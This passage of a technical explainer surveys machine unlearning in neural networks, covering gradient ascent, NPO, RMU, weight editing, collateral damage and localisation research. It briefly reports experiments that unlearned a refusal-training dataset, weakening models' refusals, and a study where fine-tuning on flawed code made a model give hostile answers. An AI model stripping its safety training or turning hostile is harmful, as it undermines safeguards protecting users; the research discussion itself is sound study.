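Overlap also means that learning one thing can erase another. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit additions that include a one, such as 4 + 1, and then on the 17 that include a two. As it learned the twos, it lost most of what it had learned about the ones. So networks forget easily, but what they forget depends on overlap rather than on anyone's choice.

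Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyse how accidental forgetting affects individual features. Training on a new task can rotate a feature's direction towards those of other features, so that they interfere more, or shrink it until the network can no longer read it. In their simplified model, a feature that the new task never activates receives no updates and survives, unless the training method also shrinks all weights a little at every step. The worst losses occur when both tasks use the same feature but need it to push the answer in opposite directions. Forgetting does not always remove the feature, because sometimes only the later layers have stopped reading it correctly, and realigning them restores performance.

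The order of the examples affects how much each one changes the weights. Suppose the clinic trains its network on one patient at a time, making the smallest change that gives the right answer. If Ada comes first, the weights become (1, 0). Ben's key then returns 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, so the network adds 0.4k₂, or (0.24, 0.32). If Ben comes first, the network adds his whole key, (0.6, 0.8). Ben's record therefore changes the weights two and a half times as much when it comes first, and the finished weights don't store the order in which the patients were added.

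A log of every change would solve only part of the problem. If Ben came last, the engineer could look up his change and subtract it, leaving (1, 0), the same result as retraining. If Ben came first, the final weights are (1, 0.8), and subtracting his change leaves (0.4, 0). Ada's answer is then 0.4, because her change was only as large as it needed to be with Ben's already in place. To get the right result, the engineer would have to restore the weights from before Ben's change and redo all the later training. In terms of Doyle's truth maintenance system, every later update would have to list all the earlier ones in its justification. Developers of large models don't normally keep such a log, and each update combines many examples.

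Without a log or the other training data, the weights may not be enough to determine the correct result of a deletion. The weights (1, 0.5) could have come from a clinic that trained on Ada and Ben, or from one that trained on Ben with the answer 1 and Cara with the answer 0.5. If Ben is deleted, retraining should give (1, 0) for the first clinic and (0, 0.5) for the second. A program that receives only the weights and Ben's record cannot determine which is correct.

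Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that this problem affects several standard learning methods and calculate how much extra information a model would have to store to avoid it. For example, a very simple classifier that remembers only the boundary between two classes would need to store roughly m times as much information about its training data to support the deletion of any m examples. This is awkward for privacy, because a model that can delete people's data without outside help has to memorise more of it.

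Companies train language models in stages, for example on general text first and on refusing dangerous requests later, which further complicates erasure. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study two models that went through the same stages in different orders. Both then undergo gradient ascent, which reverses training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. For linear regression, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between the two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one of them can stay close to any given retrained model. Giving each order its own retrained model as a target doesn't solve the problem. The gap between those two targets is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so after enough steps at least one model must miss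 its target.

In practice people stop after a few steps, since long runs of gradient ascent tend to ruin a model. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested short runs on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then tried to unlearn the safety dataset, which had taught the models to refuse. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned the safety data first, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9. When the safety data came last, it fell by only 2.9. Models that learned the safety data last forgot it least in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The damage to accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 per cent between orders.

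The two-weight network suggests one possible reason why recent lessons are slow to erase. If the network learned Ben's answer last, it gets that answer exactly right, so the slope of the error is zero and gradient ascent does not move the weights. Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that use only the forget set. Methods that also train on retained data, or that prepare for deletion during training, might avoid the problem.

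### Where exact deletion works

Exact deletion can still be possible when memories are spread over shared weights. Some simple memories store each item by adding its key, multiplied by its value, to the weights. (When the value is itself a list of numbers, the item adds a table of products, called an outer product.) With Ada and Ben, the weights become k₁ + k₂ = (1.6, 0.8). To delete Ben, the engineer subtracts his key and gets (1, 0), exactly what the memory would have held without him. This works in any order because Ben's contribution never depended on Ada's. The drawback is that recall is less accurate. Before the deletion, both keys returned 1.6 instead of 1 because nothing corrected for their overlap.

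Linear regression does correct for overlap and still allows exact deletion. Its weights depend on the data only through two running totals. One, A, adds up the outer product of each key with itself, and the other, b, adds up each key multiplied by its value. The weights are the solution of AW = b. For Ada and Ben,

A = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and b = (1.6, 0.8),

which gives W = (1, 0.5). To delete Ben, the engineer subtracts his share from both totals and solves the equation again, choosing the smallest weights if there are several solutions. The answer is (1, 0). Statisticians call this down-dating. It doesn't conflict with the result of Radić and colleagues, because the clinic has to keep the totals as well as the weights.

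Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, extended the idea to models such as logistic regression, where no such totals exist. The training loss of these models is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl, and a penalty on large weights ensures that the bowl has a single lowest point. Training ends at that point, w\*, where the slopes contributed by all the examples cancel out. If one example is deleted, they no longer cancel, and the bottom of the bowl for the remaining data is somewhere else. The method moves the weights there in one step:

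w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the slope of the loss, including its share of the penalty, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples. The term H⁻¹Δ is called the influence function of the example, and it estimates how far the weights would move if the model were retrained without it. For linear regression, the step gives exactly the weights that retraining would. For logistic regression, the curvature changes as the weights change, so a small error remains. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error that shrinks as the training set grows.

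Even a small error left by deletion can reveal what was deleted. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is zero unless a particular example was in the training data. If deletion leaves that weight tiny but not zero, anyone who inspects it knows that the example was there. They therefore add a random term to the loss during training, large enough to hide the errors that deletions leave. The result satisfies the ε and δ version of the retraining standard. Errors add up over many deletions, and when they pass a preset limit, the developer has to retrain.

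In an experiment with a million images, allowing more than 10,000 deletions before retraining reduced accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each deletion was over 250 times faster than retraining. Unusual examples were harder to remove than typical ones. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s had changed the weights most. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) argues that a single step is not enough when the data has very many dimensions.

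All of this relies on the loss having one lowest point, which training reaches by any route, so the retrained weights depend only on the remaining data and not on the order of training. But a deep network's loss has many low points, training often stops before reaching any of them, and each run can stop somewhere different. The curvature at the end of one run therefore doesn't show where another run would have finished. Guo and colleagues say that their method does not support such losses. It would also be impractical for large networks, since H has a row and a column for every weight, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights.

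Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their method only to a final linear layer, placed on top of a deep network trained on public data. A company can then delete private records exactly or almost exactly, provided it used them only to train that last layer. In the experiment with a million images, the layers underneath came from a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the method cannot delete any of those pictures.

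## How unlearning methods work and what else they damage

Guo and colleagues can delete a record from a network's last layer, but most of what a language model knows lies in the layers underneath. To change those layers without retraining, developers usually take the finished weights and train them a little more, on an objective with two parts. In simplified form, the survey by Xu and colleagues gives it as

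J(θ) = a·L₁(θ) + b·L₂(θ).

The forget loss, L₁, falls as the model moves away from the forget set. The retain loss, L₂, is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and a and b set the balance between the two losses. Some methods also penalise moving far from the original weights, but unlearning methods differ mainly in their choice of L₁. A developer who no longer has the retain set must compute L₂ on substitute text or leave L₂ out.

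### Pushing an answer down

Gradient ascent uses the simplest forget loss, which is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Each step changes θ to θ + α∇L(θ), where L is the ordinary training loss on the forget set.

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. The loss on a word is −log p, where p is the word's probability, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Before a network computes probabilities it gives each word a score, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct word's score has size 1 − p. The push on that score is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, so gradient ascent speeds up as it succeeds, unlike ordinary training. Long after the address has become very unlikely, the method is still changing weights that the model needs for other text. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as catastrophic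 collapse, in which the model loses neighbouring abilities along with the target and often produces gibberish.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a forget loss that fades out. It adapts a common way of training chat models, which uses pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected answers, and treats the forget set as a collection of them. For each one the loss is

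(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability that the current model gives the answer, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits that lower bound with preventing collapse.

For each example, an NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the example's current probability divided by its original probability. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the probability falls. With β = 1, it is 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.002 when it has fallen to a thousandth. With β = 0.1, it reaches 0.18 only after a ten-billionfold fall. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long answer is a product over all its tokens. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning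 in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

At the first step the factor is 1 for every example, so NPO pushes as hard on an address that the model could barely recall as on one it knew by heart. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) argues that the comparison with the original model biases NPO, and proposes a version without it, called SimNPO. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) writes its loss as

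−(2/β) · log σ(−β log p̄ − γ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), log p̄ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and γ is an adjustable margin. The strength of the push now depends on how well the model knows the answer at that moment. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the factor is 0.95 when p̄ is 0.9 and 0.18 when p̄ is 0.1.

For a single example, NPO and SimNPO change the length of the gradient ascent step but not its direction. In the clinic's two-weight network, Ada's answer would still fall by 0.6 for every 1 that Ben's falls. These gentler methods limit the damage mainly by stopping sooner, so some of the target may remain.

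### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on the activations inside the network instead of the answers. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u. If h(x) is the layer's activation for a text x, and h₀(x) is what it was before unlearning, the two losses are

L₁ = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set,
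L₂ = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set,

where c sets the length of the target. RMU changes the weights only in that layer and the two before it. Training pushes all text on the forbidden topic towards the same meaningless pattern, so the later layers have little to work with, while other text should pass through as before.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) acknowledges that RMU can lower a model's score on the biology questions in WMDP without greatly lowering its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model may still produce nonsense on the target topic. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this type for disturbing activations without regard to the features in them. If a feature is used in both virology and ordinary medicine, only the retain set protects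 its use in medicine.

### Changing the weights directly

Another approach is to train a copy of a model on the unwanted material and then apply the opposite weight changes to the deployed model. The developer records how much each weight changed in the copy, τ = θ(after) − θ(before), as a list called a task vector. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the deployed model's weights gives θ − ατ, with α chosen by trial.

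Suppose the clinic trains a blank copy of its network on Ben alone. The weights reach (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting them from (1, 0.5) leaves (0.4, −0.3). The smallest edit gave the same weights and did the same damage to Ada's answer. A task vector contains everything the extra training changed. One made by training on abusive messages will probably include slang and informal spelling as well as abuse, and subtracting too much of it can damage the model generally.

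ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate an edit with a formula. They treat a weight matrix W in the middle of the network as a lookup table: an activation that identifies the subject is the key k, and the matrix returns the value Wk, which helps produce the answer. ROME, which chooses the layer by an experiment called causal tracing, replaces the value for one key with a new value v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

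The matrix C is the sum of the outer products of many keys from ordinary text, like the total A in linear regression. Of all the matrices that return exactly v for the key k, the new matrix changes the values for those other keys least in total. In the clinic example, if we calculate C from Ada's and Ben's keys and set Ben's value to 0, the formula gives (1, −0.75), the same edit that protected Ada's answer and changed Cara's to −0.75.

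MEMIT edits many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a guarantee that the layer's output stays the same for a list of protected keys. It multiplies the change Δ by a matrix P that removes every direction those keys use, so that (W + ΔP)k = Wk for each of them. If the clinic protects only Ada, one direction remains for editing Ben, but protecting Cara too leaves none and makes the edit impossible. A large layer has thousands of directions, but ordinary text uses most of them at least a little. AlphaEdit therefore works in the directions that protected keys hardly use, which makes the guarantee approximate.

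These edits replace an answer instead of deleting it, a limitation Spracklen and colleagues point out for ROME and MEMIT. A symbolic system can leave a field empty, but a network returns something for every key, so the engineer must choose what the model should output instead of the address. Xu and colleagues count such an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested what remains of the old association.

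### Does shared structure cause the damage?

In two dimensions, the damage to Ada follows from her overlap with Ben, but a deep network could behave differently. The first evidence came from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024), which varied what image classifiers had to forget. Each forget set held 3,000 images and had low, medium or high entanglement with the remaining training images, called the retain set. Entanglement was measured in the activations just before the last layer, by dividing the spread within the two sets by the distance between their centres. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it averaged about 310 for the low sets, 1,077 for the medium and 1,612 for the high.

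Zhao and colleagues then compared each unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the forget, retain and test images. With every method, the unlearned model matched the retrained one less closely when entanglement was high. Methods that train the network on wrong labels did particularly badly, perhaps because teaching the network to call one picture of a cat a lorry also changes its answers for similar cat pictures in the retain set.

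However, the forget sets contain different pictures, so they may differ in more than entanglement. Zhao and colleagues also found that most methods worked less well on images that the network had memorised strongly. A cleaner test would keep the data and methods the same and change only the network.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to doing this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They applied selective gradient masking to the biology articles, which steers what a model learns from them into a small group of weights. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training steps. More masking generally separated biology further from other subjects in the final layer's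 activations, on all three measures they tried. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent.

They then had every model unlearn biology, about 3.7 per cent of the training text, by three methods:

- *Weighted gradient ascent* pushes hardest on the words that the model predicts most confidently, while also training on the retain set.
- *Weight divergence regularisation* trains on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their old values. Its loss does not use the biology text at all.
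- *RMU* steers biology text towards random activations in the seventh of the models' 16 layers.

Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds. They stopped a run once the loss on biology slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles, because any further increase would reflect general damage. They compared the models at equal forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 and the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, loss on the retained subjects rose about 4 times less in the most separated models than in the unmasked one, although under RMU the model with 20 per cent masking did about as well as the most separated ones. Under weight divergence regularisation, the rise was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

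Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. The result also comes only from small models and one subject. But unlike in earlier work, differences in the data or the unlearning method cannot explain it. Since the two experiments had consistent results, entanglement is probably one cause of the damage.

### The horse and the donkey

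The same conflict is visible in image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture that fits a written prompt. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) examined attempts to make such models unable to draw a horse. After one method, ESD, the model no longer drew a horse when the prompt contained the word "horse", but it still drew one when the prompt mentioned only jockeys, saddles or racetracks. Another method, STEREO, mostly prevented this but spoiled pictures of donkeys and zebras.

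Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods, and none both erased the target strongly and preserved related concepts well. Averaged over five targets, STEREO scored only 18 out of 100 for preserving related concepts, though the target still appeared for just 3.5 per cent of indirect prompts. SEOT, a gentler method, scored 85 for preservation, but the target appeared for 24.5 per cent of indirect prompts.

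They also prove a lower limit on the damage. Let κ be the fraction of the target's region of activations that other concepts share, and let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the target still appears. Let γ bound the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for other concepts. Then

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L limits how quickly the chance of drawing something can change as the activations move. If κ is zero, the limit allows perfect erasure without damage, and as κ grows the minimum damage grows in proportion. Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle, so with the same L and ε, the minimum damage is three times as high for a horse as for a castle. The actual damage in either case may be well above its minimum. The theorem assumes that L exists and that erasure must move the target's activations by some minimum distance. It limits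 how little the activations can move, which is not the same as how bad the pictures look.

Some of the measured overlap is also not damage. The neighbours of "horse" include "mare", which accounts for 0.78 of the 0.81, and the neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador". A model that can no longer draw dogs ought to fail on labradors, so STEREO's score of about 2 for preserving the neighbours of "dog" exaggerates the harm. The spoiled donkeys and zebras, however, are clear side effects. As with Spiderman, telling damage from intended erasure requires first deciding what the concept includes.

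### Damage outside the test set

A developer usually checks an unlearned model on the forget set, the retain set and perhaps a general exam. These checks can miss damage to knowledge that is close to the target but missing from the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues kept medicine, chemistry and earth science out of the unlearning data, and unlearning damaged these subjects more than the retained ones. Under weighted gradient ascent, the damage to them was again about four times greater in the unmasked model than in the most separated ones. Under RMU, the damage followed no clear order across the models.

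Unlearning can damage knowledge that does not look related to the target. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters unlearned entities whose internal representations strongly overlapped with those of other entities not targeted for removal. The models' knowledge of these other entities fell by an average of 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.052 when the models unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities. Knowledge of a general sample of unrelated entities fell by only 0.082 in the first case, so an ordinary retention test would have missed most of the harm. The comparison matched the number of deletions but not how thoroughly the models forgot each requested entity, which may explain part of the difference.

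Unlearning can also change what a model does in situations the developer never considered. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language may not carry over to others and can even reinforce harmful content in them. Spracklen and colleagues describe models that only partly forget a fact and fill the gap with fluent but invented details, which may be worse for the person concerned than a refusal. Such a model could give out someone else's address as the patient's.

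Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The experiment added a behaviour rather than erasing one, so it does not show that unlearning has the same effect. But unlearning also trains a model on a narrow set of examples, and testing which facts the model has forgotten or retained would not detect this kind of change.

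### One request after another

Unlike in a symbolic system, deleting the three-hundredth patient's address from a neural network can be harder than deleting the first, and it can bring back an address deleted earlier.

Damage can build up over repeated unlearning requests partly because the requests tend to resemble each other. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain that when a model unlearns many similar texts, the updates add up on the words the texts share. If hundreds of people ask a company to remove their addresses, each request may make the model a little less likely to produce "Street" and "lives at", until it has trouble with addresses in general. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds that earlier requests may already have partly erased the information the next one targets, so an update of the usual strength is too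 strong. In its experiments, a sequence of requests did more damage than the same requests carried out separately on the original model.

*FIT to Forget* follows language models through 300 requests. For each model, a version fine-tuned without the forget set serves as the reference. Retain utility is 1 when an unlearned model matches that reference on the retain set, and it falls to zero as the two move apart. The results for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, include MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems:

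| Method | Retain utility after 60 requests | Retain utility after 300 | MMLU after 300 (%) | GSM8K after 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.68 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |

Gradient ascent had ruined the model by the first check, and the model's MMLU score matched random guessing among four options. The paper's proposed method, FIT, skips redundant parts of new requests, uses gentler losses where the model depends heavily on the content, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers.

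Such a collapse may not show up in a general multiple-choice exam. After gradient ascent with a retain term, Qwen3-14B, a larger open model, scored 68 per cent on MMLU, against 80 for the reference. That score alone would suggest a damaged but usable model. But on GSM8K, where a model has to write out its working, it scored zero, against 85.

Even when a network stays accurate on everything else, it may become worse at forgetting. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, call this plasticity collapse. Later deletion requests work less well, and earlier deletions come undone even though the network hasn't been shown the deleted images again. They prove for linear models that if successive requests push the weights along a shared direction, and forgetting outweighs retention there, any component of the weights along that direction grows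 by at least a fixed percentage with each request. If that percentage were 5%, the component would be more than 18 times as large after sixty requests. To prevent this, later updates must either avoid the direction, which weakens new deletions, or cancel earlier movement along it, which can restore what the network had forgotten.

Shi and colleagues found both failures in image classifiers. When each request covered a random one per cent of the training images, accuracy on the last forget set was about 33 per cent higher than when the same methods handled a single request. This is weak evidence of failure, because a network retrained without those images would still recognise many of them from similar ones. Erasing whole classes is a better test, because a network that has never seen a class cannot name it. Three of the five methods got clearly worse at erasing classes as requests accumulated.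 The other two mostly continued to erase new classes, but old ones returned. With one of them, SalUn, most of the classes erased in requests 35 to 60 came back.

Protecting the knowledge a model should keep can weaken its forgetting. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearning with SimNPO lost 37.1 per cent of its retained knowledge over four requests about news articles. An added term that kept forgotten and retained text apart inside the network cut that loss to 3 per cent, but the forgetting score then fell by 28.1 per cent over the sequence. Some recent results are better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that, over five rounds of 80 examples, stayed close on the forget set to a model retrained without that data, and kept decent scores on the rest. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal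 Projections* (2026) restricts each update so that it barely affects earlier deletions, and reports less damage without weaker forgetting.

### Where the damage is small

RMU gives the strongest reason to think side effects need not be serious. In the Wikipedia experiment, it increased loss on the retained data about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularisation did, for the same increase in biology loss. It also did by far the least damage to the neighbouring subjects. A fourfold difference between two very small increases in loss may not matter to anyone using the model. However, these figures measure damage to other knowledge, and the biology may still be recoverable.

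FIT also did little measured harm to Llama-3-8B, which lost less than half a percentage point on MMLU and about two points on GSM8K after 300 requests. However, Qwen3-14B scored ten points below the reference on GSM8K after FIT was applied.

Spracklen and colleagues report similarly good results in reducing a bad habit of language models, which sometimes invent the names of software packages when writing code. This is dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under an invented name. Their method repeatedly samples a model's code and checks every package name against the real ones. It then applies NPO only to the invented names, trains the model to repeat the valid ones, and keeps the rest of the code close to its original form. It also varies the prompts to find new mistakes. The rate of invented packages fell by 88 per cent, including on new variations of the prompts, while scores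 on standard coding tests stayed about the same.

Wrong package names are unusually well suited to unlearning because a program can check names against a package registry, build the forget set automatically and mark the exact words to suppress. There is no comparable list of all the text from which a model could have learned someone's address.

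## Finding the weights that hold a memory

To delete a patient's address from an expert system, an engineer searches the file for it. Researchers using methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit also begin by choosing where to make the change, but a network's weights are unlabelled numbers, so they have to experiment to find which ones hold the address, a step they call localisation.

In a language model, each token has a list of activations that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the values in this list in two ways. Its attention part copies in information from earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Many researchers think MLPs store most of a model's facts. An MLP uses one weight matrix to calculate a set of coefficients, multiplies each row of a second matrix, called a value vector, by its coefficient, and adds up the results.

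### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the activations that carry a fact while the model is answering a question. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to trace facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
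2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace the activations at one token and one layer with those from the clean run.

The effect of the restored activations is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If the effect is large, those activations carry enough information about the Space Needle to bring the answer back.

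Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

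Causal tracing identifies activations, not weights, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses a method called ROME to edit MLP weights and test whether they store facts. Edits at layer 18, close to the layers identified by tracing, generalised best to rephrased prompts. On 7,500 facts, ROME made a chosen false answer more probable than the true one almost every time, and did so for 96 per cent of rephrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer remained more probable than the false one in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent before editing.

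However, these edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says about Seattle's iconic landmark. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME did much worse when tested on reversed facts and synonyms than on the edited prompt. A model edited to stop giving a patient's address might therefore still name her when asked who lives at 12 Elm Street.

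### Attribution by gradients

Another approach is to calculate how much a slight change to each weight or neuron would change the answer, and pick those with the largest effect. *SIMU* (2025) describes several unlearning methods that then update only the selected weights or neurons. One of them adds up each neuron's gradients to estimate how much it contributes to remembering the data to be erased.

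A weight can strongly affect an answer without storing it. Suppose the clinic's two-weight network has a third weight, c, which multiplies every patient's final answer. With c = 1 and W = (1, 0.5), both Ada and Ben still get the answer 1. The slope of Ben's answer is 0.6 with respect to w₁, 0.8 with respect to w₂ and 1 with respect to c. Gradient attribution therefore ranks c first, although c stores nothing specific to Ben.

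Setting c to 0 erases everyone's answer, including Ben's. If someone then trains c on Ada's record alone until her answer is 1 again, Ben's answer also returns to 1.

There is some evidence of the same problem in real networks. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that the final layers of language models have large gradients, but that unlearning works poorly when it changes only the last two layers. These layers may do more to express answers than to store them.

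Some methods try to avoid shared weights by checking the retain set too. One of these is MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (2024). If g_f is a component's gradient on the forget set and g_r is its gradient on the retain set, MemFlex selects the component when

cos(g_f, g_r) < μ and ‖g_f‖ > σ,

where μ and σ are thresholds. The component must matter for the forget set, and the two sets must pull it in sufficiently different directions. This test would exclude c, because Ada's and Ben's answers depend on it in the same way. In a small experiment on image classifiers, *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that considering both sets preserved shared representations better than considering only the forget set.

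### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing on averages over many facts, but in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them for each fact separately. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is largest.

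Larger tracing effects for a fact did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in its success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasure, which aimed to make the true answer less probable. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

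Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, not which layers can be edited to change it. Every layer adds to the same running list, so an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Tracing linked many of the 652 facts to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked. This helps with correcting a fact but is a problem for erasing one, because an edit at layer 6 that overrides a contribution from layer 18 leaves the weights at layer 18 unchanged.

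### Targeting the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the localisation method matters. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods tend to pick out the parts of a model that extract an answer and put it into the required format, because these parts affect the output most directly. Like the weight c, these parts are used for many facts. Editing them could stop the model from giving an athlete's sport in response to one type of question, while it could still give it in response to another.

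They therefore looked for the earlier stage, where MLPs add facts about a subject to its activations. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes played, using the activations after each layer. They selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. Facts with more varied answers needed a different method, so they first found the components that directly affected the output, then the MLPs that most influenced the answer through those components.

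In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, researchers changed the sport that the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning only the components that a localisation method had selected. The main comparisons used about the same number of trainable parameters for each method. The edited models then answered multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing. Those edited at the lookup stage gave the new sport far more often than the others.

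The methods also differed in the relearning test, in which Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits at the lookup stage. Probes could still read almost all the original sports from the early layers after the tracing-based edits. The probe result is weaker evidence, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers.

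The advantage did not appear in every test. When the task was to make the model associate every athlete in one sport with golf instead, most localisation methods did about equally well. On the more varied facts, relearning recovered almost nothing with any method, so that test could not be used to rank them. Finding the lookup stage also took manual analysis for each dataset, which would be hard to repeat for every deletion request.

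### Editing the wrong weights on purpose

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether localisation helps unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They used three localisation methods, including MemFlex, to choose 10 per cent of the value vectors in two language models. They then made the models unlearn facts about fictional authors by changing only those vectors. Changing a random 10 per cent gave an equally good or better balance between forgetting and retention.

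The localisation methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right ones. They first trained a model on the retain set alone, as a reference for successful unlearning. They then trained only a random 10 per cent of its value vectors on the forget set, so everything the model learned from that set had to be in those vectors. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by changing either those vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

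Choosing the right vectors over the wrong ones made no significant difference with any of four unlearning methods in either model. With NPO, for example, the Llama model scored 0.619 for balancing forgetting and retention with the right vectors and 0.625 with the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also trained the vectors directly to reproduce the reference model's MLP outputs, and the wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones.

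Many different weight changes can therefore produce the same forgetting in the output. But in the runs that changed the wrong vectors, the vectors trained on the forget set kept exactly the values that training had given them, while changes to other weights compensated. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting from outputs, including how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest. These measures cannot show whether the facts would come back more easily when the vectors trained on them were left unchanged. The result is compatible, then, with that of Guo and colleagues, who found the largest differences when they changed the question format or retrained the model.

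### LACUNA

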